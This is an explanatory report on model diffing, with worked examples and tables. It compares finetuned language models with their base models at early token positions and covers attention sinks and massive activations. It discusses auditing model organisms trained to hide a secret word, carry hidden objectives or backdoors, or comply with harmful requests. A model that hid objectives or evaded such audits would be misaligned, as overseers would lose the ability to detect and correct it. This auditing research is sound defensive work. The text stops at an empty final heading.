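# Finetuning changes at early token positions and how to use them in model audits

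## Token positions, finetuning and comparing two models

Finetuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of texts. To find out what this training changed, researchers can compare the finetuned model with the original, a method they call model diffing. Some of its clearest results come from comparing the two models on the opening words of texts unrelated to the finetuning.

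In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) finetuned Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The documents all give the same false advice about baking cakes: heat the oven to 450°F, use butter straight from the freezer, add a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and cool the hot cake in the freezer. The researchers then ran the original and finetuned models on random web text, subtracted the original model's internal state from the finetuned model's at the first few tokens, and decoded the result into words. "Culinary" ranked first, and "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" ranked lower. Random web text hardly has a topic after five tokens, so the baking words must come from the difference between the models.

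### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, whose positions are numbered from 0. "The old harbour was quiet" might become five tokens at positions 0 to 4. Some tokenizers also put a fixed beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 0 of every text. This shifts the text's own tokens by one position, so the first token and the first word can be different. Llama and Mistral models use a BOS token, but Qwen models don't, so their position 0 holds the first token of the text itself.

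The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Each layer computes something and adds it to the vector at each position instead of replacing that vector, which is why researchers speak of a residual stream. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models represent cause and effect, describes the vector after any given layer as the running sum of all the contributions up to that point. Here, "activation" means this vector at one layer and one position, so a text of 100 tokens in a 36-layer model gives 3,600 activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores are its prediction of the next token.

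Each layer has two parts, an MLP and attention. The MLP processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. For each position, attention scores every position it may draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to add a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one.

### What each position can draw on

The important word in that description is "may". A model that generates text from left to right cannot use words that don't exist yet, so during training a causal mask hides them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual recipe: add minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes its weight exactly zero. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the weight is

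$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=0}^{i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad j \le i.$$

The sum in the denominator has $i+1$ terms. At position 0 it has one term, so the first position attends only to itself, with a weight of 1 whatever the score. At position 4 it has five terms, and if all five scores were equal, each token would get a weight of 0.2. Adding layers doesn't give a position access to later tokens. Position 4 at layer 20 draws on positions 0 to 4 at layer 19, and none of those had access to position 5 either.

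Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, gave Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B eight prompts that shared a BOS token and differed afterwards. At every layer they measured, the activation at position 0 was identical across the prompts (standard deviation of zero), while the activation at position 1 varied with the second token.

When two models are compared at position 0 and the token there is a BOS token, each model has one fixed vector at that position, so the difference between them is fixed too. Ten thousand texts therefore give no more information about the difference than one text does. The difference can still reflect the finetuning, because the two models have different weights and so produce different vectors, but it contains no information about the text that follows. At position 4 the texts do differ, though after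 a BOS token the model has only four tokens of actual text to process.

### Full finetuning and LoRA

The weights of a model are the numbers in the matrices that its layers apply. Finetuning adjusts them so that the model predicts the new training texts better. The base model here is the model before the finetuning under study, even if it has already gone through chat training, as Gemma had. Narrow finetuning uses new data that all share one topic, format or behaviour.

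In full finetuning, every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources. It leaves an original matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$. The finetuned layer then uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many.

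Most of the models that Minder and colleagues studied were LoRA finetunes. To test whether the readable traces depend on LoRA, they retrained three small models on three sets of false facts with full finetuning. Both methods left a clear trace, and full finetuning left a slightly stronger one.

Finetuning a model on text about cakes can change how it processes a page about harbours, because a transformer applies the same matrices at every position of every text. It has no separate weights for baking, so a change to a matrix can show up anywhere, including at position 0. Some change on unrelated text is therefore expected, but this doesn't explain why a person can identify the finetuning topic from that change.

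### The activation difference

The quantity behind the cake result is a subtraction. Run both models on the same text, pick a layer $\ell$ and a position $j$, and take

$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{finetuned}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j},$$

where $h$ is the activation. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers here are invented:

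| Position | Base model | Finetuned model | Difference | Length of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (60, 1) | (63, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2.3, 1.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

The length is the ordinary Euclidean one: for position 1, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.5.

Subtraction makes sense only because the finetuned model began as a copy of the base model, so a given direction plays roughly the same role in both. This wouldn't necessarily be true of two models trained separately from scratch, and it isn't guaranteed even with a copy. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a whole representation could rotate during finetuning without any important change in what the model does, and the rotation would still show up as a difference in a plain subtraction.

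The activation difference on a single text also reflects much that is specific to that text. Minder and colleagues therefore use the mean activation difference over 10,000 texts, computed separately for each of the first five positions. Averaging tends to cancel what varies between texts, leaving what finetuning adds to all of them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same average to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

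### What an auditor has and lacks

An auditor usually has both sets of weights, and so can run any text through either model, record activations at any layer and position, insert vectors, and compare outputs. The auditor doesn't have the finetuning data and doesn't know what the finetuning was for. Minder and colleagues adopt these conditions for their method, although the graders who score its results do know the finetuning's purpose.

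Other diffing methods need either less access or more. The methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) need only the models' replies. They send the same prompts to both models, look for systematic differences, and produce hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more". They suit an outsider who can query a company's model but cannot download it, though they don't show activations. The stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues needs more access. It retrains a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, on combinations of the old and new models with the old and new data, and picks out features that shift when either the model or the data changes. It isolated features tied to hidden behaviours. The researchers list its need for the finetuning data as a limitation, since an auditor who already had that data could start by reading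 it.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) argue for comparing a suspicious model with its base model rather than studying it alone. Hidden objectives, sycophancy and similar problems typically enter a model during finetuning, they argue, so they lie in the difference between the two models and not in either one alone. This seems right if the base model is free of such problems. A fault that was present before finetuning is in both models, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's can remove it.

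Testing any of these methods requires models whose secret the researchers know. They build model organisms for the purpose: models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property, much as biologists breed flies with a known mutation. Minder and colleagues examined 33 organisms made from seven models:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, like the cake model.
- Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also makes a model misbehave more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment.
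- Six played Taboo, a guessing game in which the model hides a word and gives hints.
- One had acquired a love of cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

Nearly all the evidence about early positions comes from model organisms like these, which are deliberately finetuned to be narrow. Minder and colleagues themselves doubt that this finetuning is a good proxy for the broad training that commercial chat models receive.

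### Largest, most readable, most consequential

"Finetuning changes concentrate at early positions" could mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

It could be about size, which is measured by the length of the activation difference. In the invented table, this length is largest at position 0 by a factor of six. There is some reason to expect the same pattern in real models, since the first position is often an attention sink, a position that receives much attention whatever its content and whose activation is unusually large. When the activation is that large, the difference can also be large for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned.

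The question could be about legibility, meaning at which position the difference decodes to words that reveal the training topic. If the first dimension in the table is a general scale and the second represents baking, all of the baking signal is at position 1, which has the smaller of the two differences. Real cases are less clear-cut, and the difference at a sink position may also be readable. Minder and colleagues found that the most informative position varied with the model and the organism, and that later positions generally carried less information, though still some.

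It could also be about behaviour, meaning the positions where the two models' next-token predictions diverge most. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares these predictions by subtracting the base model's score for each possible next token from the finetuned model's score in the same context, then pooling the results over many texts and positions. The resulting ranked list of tokens is useful for guessing the topic, but an auditor who wants to learn where the outputs change would have to keep the positions separate. These positions need not be the ones where activations differ most. A difference halfway through the network can be large and easy to interpret but hardly change the prediction at that position if later layers make little use of it, and a small difference can change the most likely token when two were nearly tied.

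"Early" is ambiguous too, since it can mean early in the sequence or early in the model's reply. In web text, positions 0 to 4 are the start of the page. In a conversation, they are the start of the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the system message, the user's turn and the assistant's turn. If the template, the system message and the question take up 40 tokens, the first token of the reply is at position 40, and the model can draw on everything before it.

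Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how readable the activation difference is at each position in this structure. They took Taboo organisms built from four chat models and used a second model, trained to describe activations in words, to look for the hidden word in the difference. The positions most informative about the secret word came before the user's prompt. Success peaked at the template tokens around the system message in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, and at those of the user's turn in Gemma-3-27B. Because of the causal mask, these activations don't depend on what the user goes on to ask, so an auditor can read them without designing a prompt. The template tokens that open the assistant's turn were the least informative. This result doesn't show how the difference develops along the reply itself.

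## Finding attention sinks and massive activations before comparing models

An auditor who wants to compare two models position by position should first find out which positions are already unusual in the base model. In most language models the first position is unusual whatever token stands there: it is an attention sink, and its activation contains a few enormous numbers, which researchers call massive activations. (The name is slightly awkward: a massive activation is one entry of an activation vector, not the whole vector.)

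*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an entry as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. It reports that the four largest entries in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Massive entries in this model occur in only two of its 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline.

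### How a sink forms

Attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Gu, Pang and colleagues tested this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) by training models of up to 1 billion parameters with an attention function whose weights didn't have to add up to 1, and no sinks emerged. The constraint explains why models have sinks, but not why the sink is usually at the start.

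The first position differs from the others because it attends only to itself. A layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. Each head turns the activations into value vectors with one matrix, mixes them according to the attention weights, and converts the result back with another matrix. At position 0 there is nothing to mix, so the whole attention step reduces to one matrix multiplication:

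$$\text{attention}(\tilde h_0) = W\,\tilde h_0, \qquad W = \sum_g W_O^{(g)} W_V^{(g)},$$

where $\tilde h_0$ is the activation at position 0 after rescaling, $g$ runs over the heads, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the two matrices. $W$ depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced what follows from this. In the early layers, the fixed map steers the activation at position 0 towards one particular direction, $s$, to which the MLP of an early layer is extremely sensitive. For a few output dimensions $k$, that MLP computes approximately

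$$\text{MLP}_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

with a very large $\lambda_k$. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so they produce almost nothing. The first token has a large one, and squaring makes it larger. Because the affected dimensions share the same $s$, they jump together and keep nearly fixed ratios. The 2024 numbers fit this: 2,622 to 1,547 and 802 to 477 are both ratios of about 1.7.

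In Llama 2 7B, the jump happens in the second of 32 layers. The residual stream then carries the huge values forward, because later layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. A layer near the end of the network cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. Massive activations are therefore at full strength in a comparison at a middle layer but may barely affect one at the final layer.

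The rescaling before each attention step and each MLP turns these values into a sink. Ignoring the learned scaling factor per dimension that follows, it gives every activation the same length, the square root of the number of dimensions, or 64 in Llama 2 7B. A vector with entries of 2,622 and 1,547 has a length of about 3,044, so rescaling multiplies it by 0.021. The two large entries become 55 and 33, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Nearly everything that depended on the particular word is gone, so the heads that follow receive almost the same vector in every text.

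A head scores a token by comparing the current token's query vector with the other token's key vector. If the first token's key is nearly constant, training can shape the queries to point towards it. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys, and that the token scores highly because the angle between its key and the query is small. Its value vector is also short, so a head that attends to the sink adds little to the current token.

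A model can still depend on its massive activations. When Sun and colleagues (2024) set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, mean accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy unchanged, so the model needed the values but not their variation from text to text. The effect of zeroing varies by model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Zeroing raised perplexity from 7 to over 18,000 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma 3 12B. They found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B.

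### Where the 2026 accounts disagree

Researchers broadly agree that massive activations depend more on a token's position than on which token it is. Sun and colleagues (2026) put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in the first position, and 99.65% of them developed massive activations. The lowest share among seven Llama and Qwen models was 98.40%. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data. Tokens that developed massive activations in the first position rarely did so at later positions.

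The first dispute is about the MLP's nonlinear function, SiLU, which the squared formula assumes leaves its input almost unchanged for these tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this in six models by comparing the function's input with its output. If the assumption holds, the cosine similarity of the two and the ratio of their lengths should both be close to 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama 2 7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption fits only Llama 2 7B, although the values for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model are similar, at 0.92 and 0.77.

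They attribute the spike to a single dimension of the MLP's input. In Llama 3.2 1B this is dimension 894. In their example its value at the first token was 8.8, while no other entry there reached 2. They fed the MLP random vectors and moved the largest entry to dimension 894, which produced massive activations. Moving it to dimension 0 or 1,742 didn't. They then overwrote dimension 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences. Sufficiently negative values removed the massive activations and cut the first token's average share of attention in the next layer from 0.89 to about 0.46. (Some of the remaining 0.46 comes from the causal mask, because early tokens have few other positions to attend to.)

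These two accounts seem more similar than the objection suggests. Mao and colleagues also derive an output that grows with the square of the input, and the squared formula gives roughly a single controlling dimension when $s$ points along one axis. Sun and colleagues (2026) limited their detailed derivation to Llama 2 7B and expected the details to differ in other models.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes massive activations more to the rescaling step. Its main example is Qwen3-4B, where they emerge in layer 7. In that layer, the learned scaling factors before the MLP enlarge the first token's activations far more than those of other tokens, and the MLP then amplifies them further. Sinks appear in the next layer. The title overstates how general this is. Sun and colleagues (2026) list two contributing MLPs in Qwen2.5 7B, and in Phi-2 and OPT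 the values build up gradually over many layers.

They found that in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, the first token's activation after layer 7 points in almost the same direction for every input. Whichever account is right, averaging over thousands of texts may therefore add little at position 0, even in a model without a BOS token.

### Self-attention, value mixing and position encoding

Researchers also disagree about what makes the first position special. It often holds a BOS token, it has its own position encoding, and the causal mask forces it to attend only to itself. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these three factors in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. Most recent open models represent order with RoPE, or rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position.

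They removed the BOS token and gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. In a second experiment, they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. The table shows the percentage of heads in which the token was a sink.

| Model | First token | First token, rotation changed | Sixteenth token | Sixteenth token, forced to attend to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93 | 93 | 1 | 84 |
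| Llama 3.2 3B | 92 | 91 | 0 | 74 |
| Qwen2 7B | 82 | 79 | 0 | 51 |
| Pythia 1B | 73 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3 | 15 | 4 | 15 |

Changing the rotation hardly weakened any sink, while forced self-attention created one in the middle of the text. The effect was much smaller in Mistral.

Kiya and colleagues think the underlying cause is that the token's value vector is not mixed with others. To test this without changing the attention weights, they used texts made of one repeated token. Attention spreads over many positions in such a text, but all the value vectors are identical, so mixing them changes nothing. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When the researchers inserted one different token, the massive activations appeared only up to that point. Three of the five models followed this pattern consistently, while the results for Mistral and Pythia depended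 more on the choice of tokens.

The experiments don't completely rule out rotary encoding as a cause, because they changed only the first token's key. The researchers acknowledge that queries, or the interaction of queries and keys, could still contribute. Position encoding can also create a sink in GPT-2, which instead adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) replaced the first position's vector with the second's, and attention to the first token fell to 3% of its normal level. When they erased the token's own vector, attention stayed at 99.7% of normal. They argue that different architectures form sinks through different circuits, which fits both results.

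Attention sinks can form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Adding a rescaling step after each attention block and MLP cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sink heads barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing the usual rescaling with a bounded function cut the largest activation to 153, and that model had more sinks than the original. An auditor who looks only for large activations could miss these sinks.

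### Delimiters, newlines and a relocated BOS token

Sun and colleagues (2024) sorted models by where their massive activations occur. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the starting token. Llama 2 7B also has them at the first full stop or newline. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B also have them at other delimiters and at words that carry little meaning, such as "and" and "of". In Mixtral, these extra tokens mostly occur early in long texts, which is where an auditor of early positions will look.

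Delimiters seem to reach this state in a similar way. According to Sun and colleagues (2026), several early heads make a full stop or newline attend mostly to itself, so it is nearly as isolated as the first token. The same matrix multiplication then moves it towards the direction that triggers the MLP. Chat templates often contain newlines, so some of their tokens could be sinks too, which is worth checking at the template positions where Blasi Núñez and colleagues found the most readable differences.

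An attention sink can move with the BOS token. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the BOS token with the sixteenth token, BOS was a sink in its new position in 76% of heads in Llama 2 7B, 64% in Mistral 7B and 43% in Llama 3.2 3B. The ordinary token now in first position was still a sink in about 90% of heads in the two Llama models, but in Mistral the share of heads with a first-position sink fell from 98% to 17%. Leaving out the BOS token when running Mistral can therefore remove most of the first-position sink. Two analyses of the same model may give different results at position 0 only because the tokenizer added a BOS token in one and not the other.

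### Hybrid linear-attention models

Some newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, use ordinary attention in only some layers. The other layers use linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in these hybrids peak immediately before an ordinary attention layer. In models with one ordinary attention layer in twelve, the peak came there in at least 99.4% of cases for every type of linear attention they tried.

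The values between peaks stay higher when the peaks are closer together. In one design with 1.3 billion parameters, the values between two peaks averaged 18% of the lower peak when every twelfth layer used ordinary attention, and 78% when every third layer did. In conventional transformers, where every layer uses ordinary attention, the peaks merge into one long plateau.

The choice of layer therefore matters in an audit. A single middle layer may fall between two peaks and show nothing unusual at a position that the next ordinary attention layer uses as a sink. The token with the largest values also changes more often from layer to layer than in a conventional model, so Su and colleagues first use attention to choose the sink token, then follow its activation through the layers.

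### A test for sink positions

The test needs only the base model and some ordinary text. Gu and colleagues used 100 texts of 64 tokens each, which is a reasonable start. The tokenizer settings should be the same as in the later comparison, above all whether there is a BOS token. At each layer $\ell$ and position $j$, record the length of the activation, its ratio to the median length in the same text, and its largest entry:

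$$n_{\ell,j} = \lVert h_{\ell,j} \rVert_2, \qquad r_{\ell,j} = \frac{n_{\ell,j}}{\operatorname{median}_i\, n_{\ell,i}}, \qquad m_{\ell,j} = \max_k |h_{\ell,j,k}|.$$

The 2024 criterion is that $m_{\ell,j}$ is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median entry. There is no agreed cut-off for $r_{\ell,j}$, but the sink is usually easy to see in a plot of $r_{\ell,j}$ over positions.

Next, measure the attention that each position receives from later ones. For head $g$ in layer $\ell$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the average share is

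$$s^{(\ell,g)}_j = \frac{1}{T-1-j}\sum_{i=j+1}^{T-1} a^{(\ell,g)}_{ij},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Gu and colleagues, who also include the token's attention to itself, count a head as having a sink at $j$ if the share exceeds 0.3. They then report the percentage of heads that pass. The last few positions have too few later tokens for this average to mean much.

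All the texts need to be the same length, because the first token gets a larger average share of attention in short ones. If every token spread its attention evenly over the positions it can use, the first token would get an average share of 0.21 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.06 in a text of 64. Ran-Milo and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only attention from the second half of the text.

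Averages by position work well for the first token, but not for delimiters, which can be anywhere. Suppose that in one text out of fifty, position 3 is a newline with an activation length of 1,000, while in the other 49 texts the length at that position is 30. The mean rises to about 49 and the median stays at 30, so you can't tell from either number that a single token had a very large activation. It is better to list every text and position that exceeds the cut-offs and look at the tokens there.

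A position that passes both tests is a sink with massive activations. A high attention share without large activations suggests a design like the ones with extra rescaling. Large activations can also occur at positions that don't receive a high share. In a text of one repeated token, for example, every position in Llama 3 8B has massive activations, so attention spreads out and the percentage of heads with a sink at the first token drops from 99% to zero.

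### Does finetuning move the sinks?

There is some reason to expect that finetuning doesn't move attention sinks, since they form early in pretraining and finetuning is usually short by comparison. In a small model that Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But sinks don't have to form at the first position. In the same study, models that treated the opening tokens of a text as a prefix, with no causal mask among them, developed sinks on several of those tokens.

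In 2024, Sun and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Mistral models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that massive activations kept nearly the same values and locations. Mixtral was an exception, because its newline token no longer had them after instruction tuning. They compared plots for only a few inputs and left further study for later work.

Gu and colleagues measured the percentage of attention heads with a sink at the first token before and after finetuning. It went from 99.02 to 98.85 in Llama 3 8B, from 92.47 to 92.88 in Llama 2 7B, from 91.69 to 90.94 in Llama 2 13B, and from 97.49 to 88.34 in Mistral 7B. They call the overall effect insignificant. That seems fair for the Llama models, but the nine-point drop in Mistral is not negligible, though the first token clearly remained a sink.

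More recently, Su and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Kimi Linear, a hybrid model. The peaks and plateaus appeared at closely matching layers, but the sizes of the massive activations differed. Training after pretraining can therefore change the size of a sink without moving it.

### Sinks under harmful finetuning

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, studied sinks in a less benign setting. A company offers to finetune its safety-trained model on customers' data, and some of that data teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. For each text, the researchers take the token that receives the most attention from all others as the sink. The sink value $\alpha_g$ of a head is the average attention that the other tokens give to it in that head. They then define

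$$d_g = \alpha_g(X_{\text{harmful}}) - \alpha_g(X_{\text{refusal}}),$$

where both datasets contain harmful prompts, one with compliant answers and the other with safe ones. They call $d_g$ the sink divergence. A positive value means that the head attends more to the sink when the answer is harmful. Both terms come from the same model, so $d_g$ doesn't measure how a sink changed between the base model and the finetuned one.

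Liu and colleagues counted the heads with positive divergence after finetuning with different shares of harmful data. With Lisa, an existing defence, the count rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share went from zero to one half. If the model was Llama 3 8B, which they used in most of their experiments, the count rose from 54% to 57% of its 1,024 heads. The rise fits their hypothesis that these heads are involved in learning harmful behaviour, but it is small. They also switched off heads of each kind. In the heading and conclusion, they write that removing heads with positive divergence made the model less harmful, but they write the reverse in a sentence of the same passage, so this result is hard to rely on.

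Their defence adds a penalty to the usual training loss $f(w)$ whenever a head's divergence is positive:

$$f(w) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{g \in H}\max(0,\, d_g).$$

$H$ is the set of all heads, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiment, the researchers finetuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. After ordinary finetuning, the model gave unsafe replies to 27.6% of unseen malicious instructions. Lisa reduced this to 14.8%, and the new penalty reduced it to 8.9%, with slightly better mathematics scores than ordinary finetuning. More than 96% of heads shifted towards negative divergence. The unsafe rate also fell from 27.3% to 8.2% in Gemma 2 9B and from 27.3% to 11.3% in Qwen2.5 14B.

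These results show that training can change how strongly heads use a sink on particular kinds of text, and that penalising this can accompany safer behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the sinks cause the harm, because the penalty requires examples of harmful and safe answers during training, and the model may benefit from that information in some other way. The results also don't show whether the sink itself moved or its activation grew.

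An auditor can run the test for sink positions on the base and finetuned models with the same neutral texts, then compare the flagged positions, activation lengths and attention shares. The lengths are worth comparing even if all the positions match, because the MLP's output grows with the square of the component that triggers it. A 1% increase in that component makes the output about 2% larger. For a massive activation of 2,600, that is a change of about 52, in a model whose median entry is 0.2.

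## Measuring how much each position changed

After identifying the sinks, the auditor can measure how much each position changed between the two models. Several reasonable metrics exist, and they can rank the positions in opposite orders.

In an invented example, a text has 128 tokens. In the base model, the activation at the first position has a length of 2,000, and the other 127 activations each have a length of 50. Finetuning moves the first activation by 40 and each of the others by 5.

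| Measure | First position | Each other position |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference | 40 | 5 |
| Share of the total squared change | 33.5% | 0.5% |
| Length relative to the base activation | 2% | 10% |
| Cosine similarity of the two activations | 0.9998 | 0.995 |

The cosines are calculated on the assumption that each difference is at right angles to the base activation. The squared change is 1,600 at the first position and 127 × 25 = 3,175 at all the others together, so one position in 128 accounts for about a third of the total. Relative to the length of the base activation, however, the change is only 2% at the first position and 10% at every other position. For the same pair of models, it can therefore be correct to report that the change is concentrated at the first position, using squared change, and that the first position changed least, using relative change.

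### Raw and relative length

The raw length $\lVert\delta_j\rVert$ works well for positions whose activations are about the same size, but a sink's activation is much larger than the rest. Ruscio and colleagues measured the activation at position 0 in Llama-3.2-3B. Its length is 1.1 before the first layer and 20 after it, then stays between 593 and 595 from layer 5 to layer 20. That is around 14 times the typical length at later positions. The ratio is about the same in Mistral-7B, where the length peaks at 265. A 1% change in the Llama sink therefore has a length of about 6, which would be a 14% change at a later position of typical length.

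A sink can also change greatly for reasons unrelated to any topic. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 that can run without layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each attention block and MLP. In standard GPT-2 models, the first token's activation is nearly ten times as long as the others. In the version of GPT-2 Medium without layer normalisation, its length stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer, much like that of other tokens. If an auditor subtracted one model's activations from the other's, the raw difference would be largest at the first position because layer normalisation had been removed, not because the model had learned a new subject.

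Dividing by the base activation gives the relative length:

$$\rho_j = \frac{\lVert\delta_j\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{base}}_j\rVert}.$$

There is a good reason to prefer this measure. Later layers rescale an activation before they use it, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) gives an approximation for how a small change passes through that step:

$$\text{Norm}(h+\delta) - \text{Norm}(h) \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{r(h)},$$

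where $r(h)$ is the root mean square of the activation's entries and $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the change at right angles to the activation. Dividing by $r(h)$ makes the invented change of 40 at the first position five times smaller than the change of 5 elsewhere. The part of the change that is parallel to the activation disappears altogether. If finetuning had merely stretched the first activation from 2,000 to 2,040, the raw difference would still be 40, but the next layer would receive almost the same input as before.

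Relative length has its own weakness at a sink, because a few massive entries make up nearly all of the denominator. Suppose the first activation in the example has a length of 50 without those entries, and the whole change of 40 is in the remaining dimensions. Those dimensions have then changed by 80%, but the relative length is still 2%. This could matter in the last layers, where the model cancels the massive entries and the other dimensions again make up a larger share of the activation. Relative length is therefore worth computing both with and without the massive dimensions.

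Neither length measures how much the change affects the model. Many later positions attend to a sink, so a small change there can affect all of them, although the sink's short value vectors limit the effect.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* avoids the problem by discarding the length of each mean activation difference. It computes a typical activation length for the layer, leaving out the first three tokens because their activations are often unnaturally long. In the invented example, including the sink would raise the average length over the first five positions from 50 to 440. The researchers then rescale each difference to the typical length before decoding it or steering with it. Because this gives every position's difference the same length, the cake words from the opening of this report don't show where the change was largest.

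### Cosine similarity and sparse features

The cosine similarity of the base and finetuned activations measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos_j = \frac{h^{\text{base}}_j \cdot h^{\text{finetuned}}_j}{\lVert h^{\text{base}}_j\rVert\,\lVert h^{\text{finetuned}}_j\rVert}.$$

Two vectors can differ noticeably even when their cosine similarity is close to 1. If they have equal length, a similarity of 0.996 means they are 9% of that length apart, and 0.96 means they are 28% apart. Cosine similarity is even less sensitive to change at a sink, because the massive entries almost entirely determine the vector's direction.

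*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared cosine similarity with a finer measure. Chopra finetuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools. The tool-calling copy had 50 training examples, and the others had 2,000 each. On held-out texts from each copy's task, he compared activations before and after finetuning. He then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the resulting features. The last two columns of the table show how much of the variation in the differences lies along a single direction.

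| Task | Raw cosine, layer 7 | Feature cosine, layer 7 | Raw cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 22 | Largest direction, layer 7 | Largest direction, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 79% | 33% |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 | 68% | 17% |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 | 89% | 20% |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 75% | 18% |

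The raw cosines never fall below 0.96, while the feature cosines fall as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that the activations' meaning drifts substantially even though the activations appear stable.

This is a fair warning against relying on raw cosines, but the gap between the two columns probably overstates the drift. A feature in this kind of autoencoder stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1, an input that falls from 1.05 to 0.95 takes the feature from 1.05 to zero, so a 10% change looks like a complete loss. Chopra reports no comparison with random changes of the same size, which would show how much of the drop comes from thresholds alone. As computed above, a raw cosine of 0.96 also already allows for a sizeable change.

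The cosines are averages over all the tokens in a text. In a text of 128 tokens, an unusual first token contributes less than 1% of the average, so these results neither support nor contradict the idea that change is concentrated at early positions.

### When 10,000 texts give one vector

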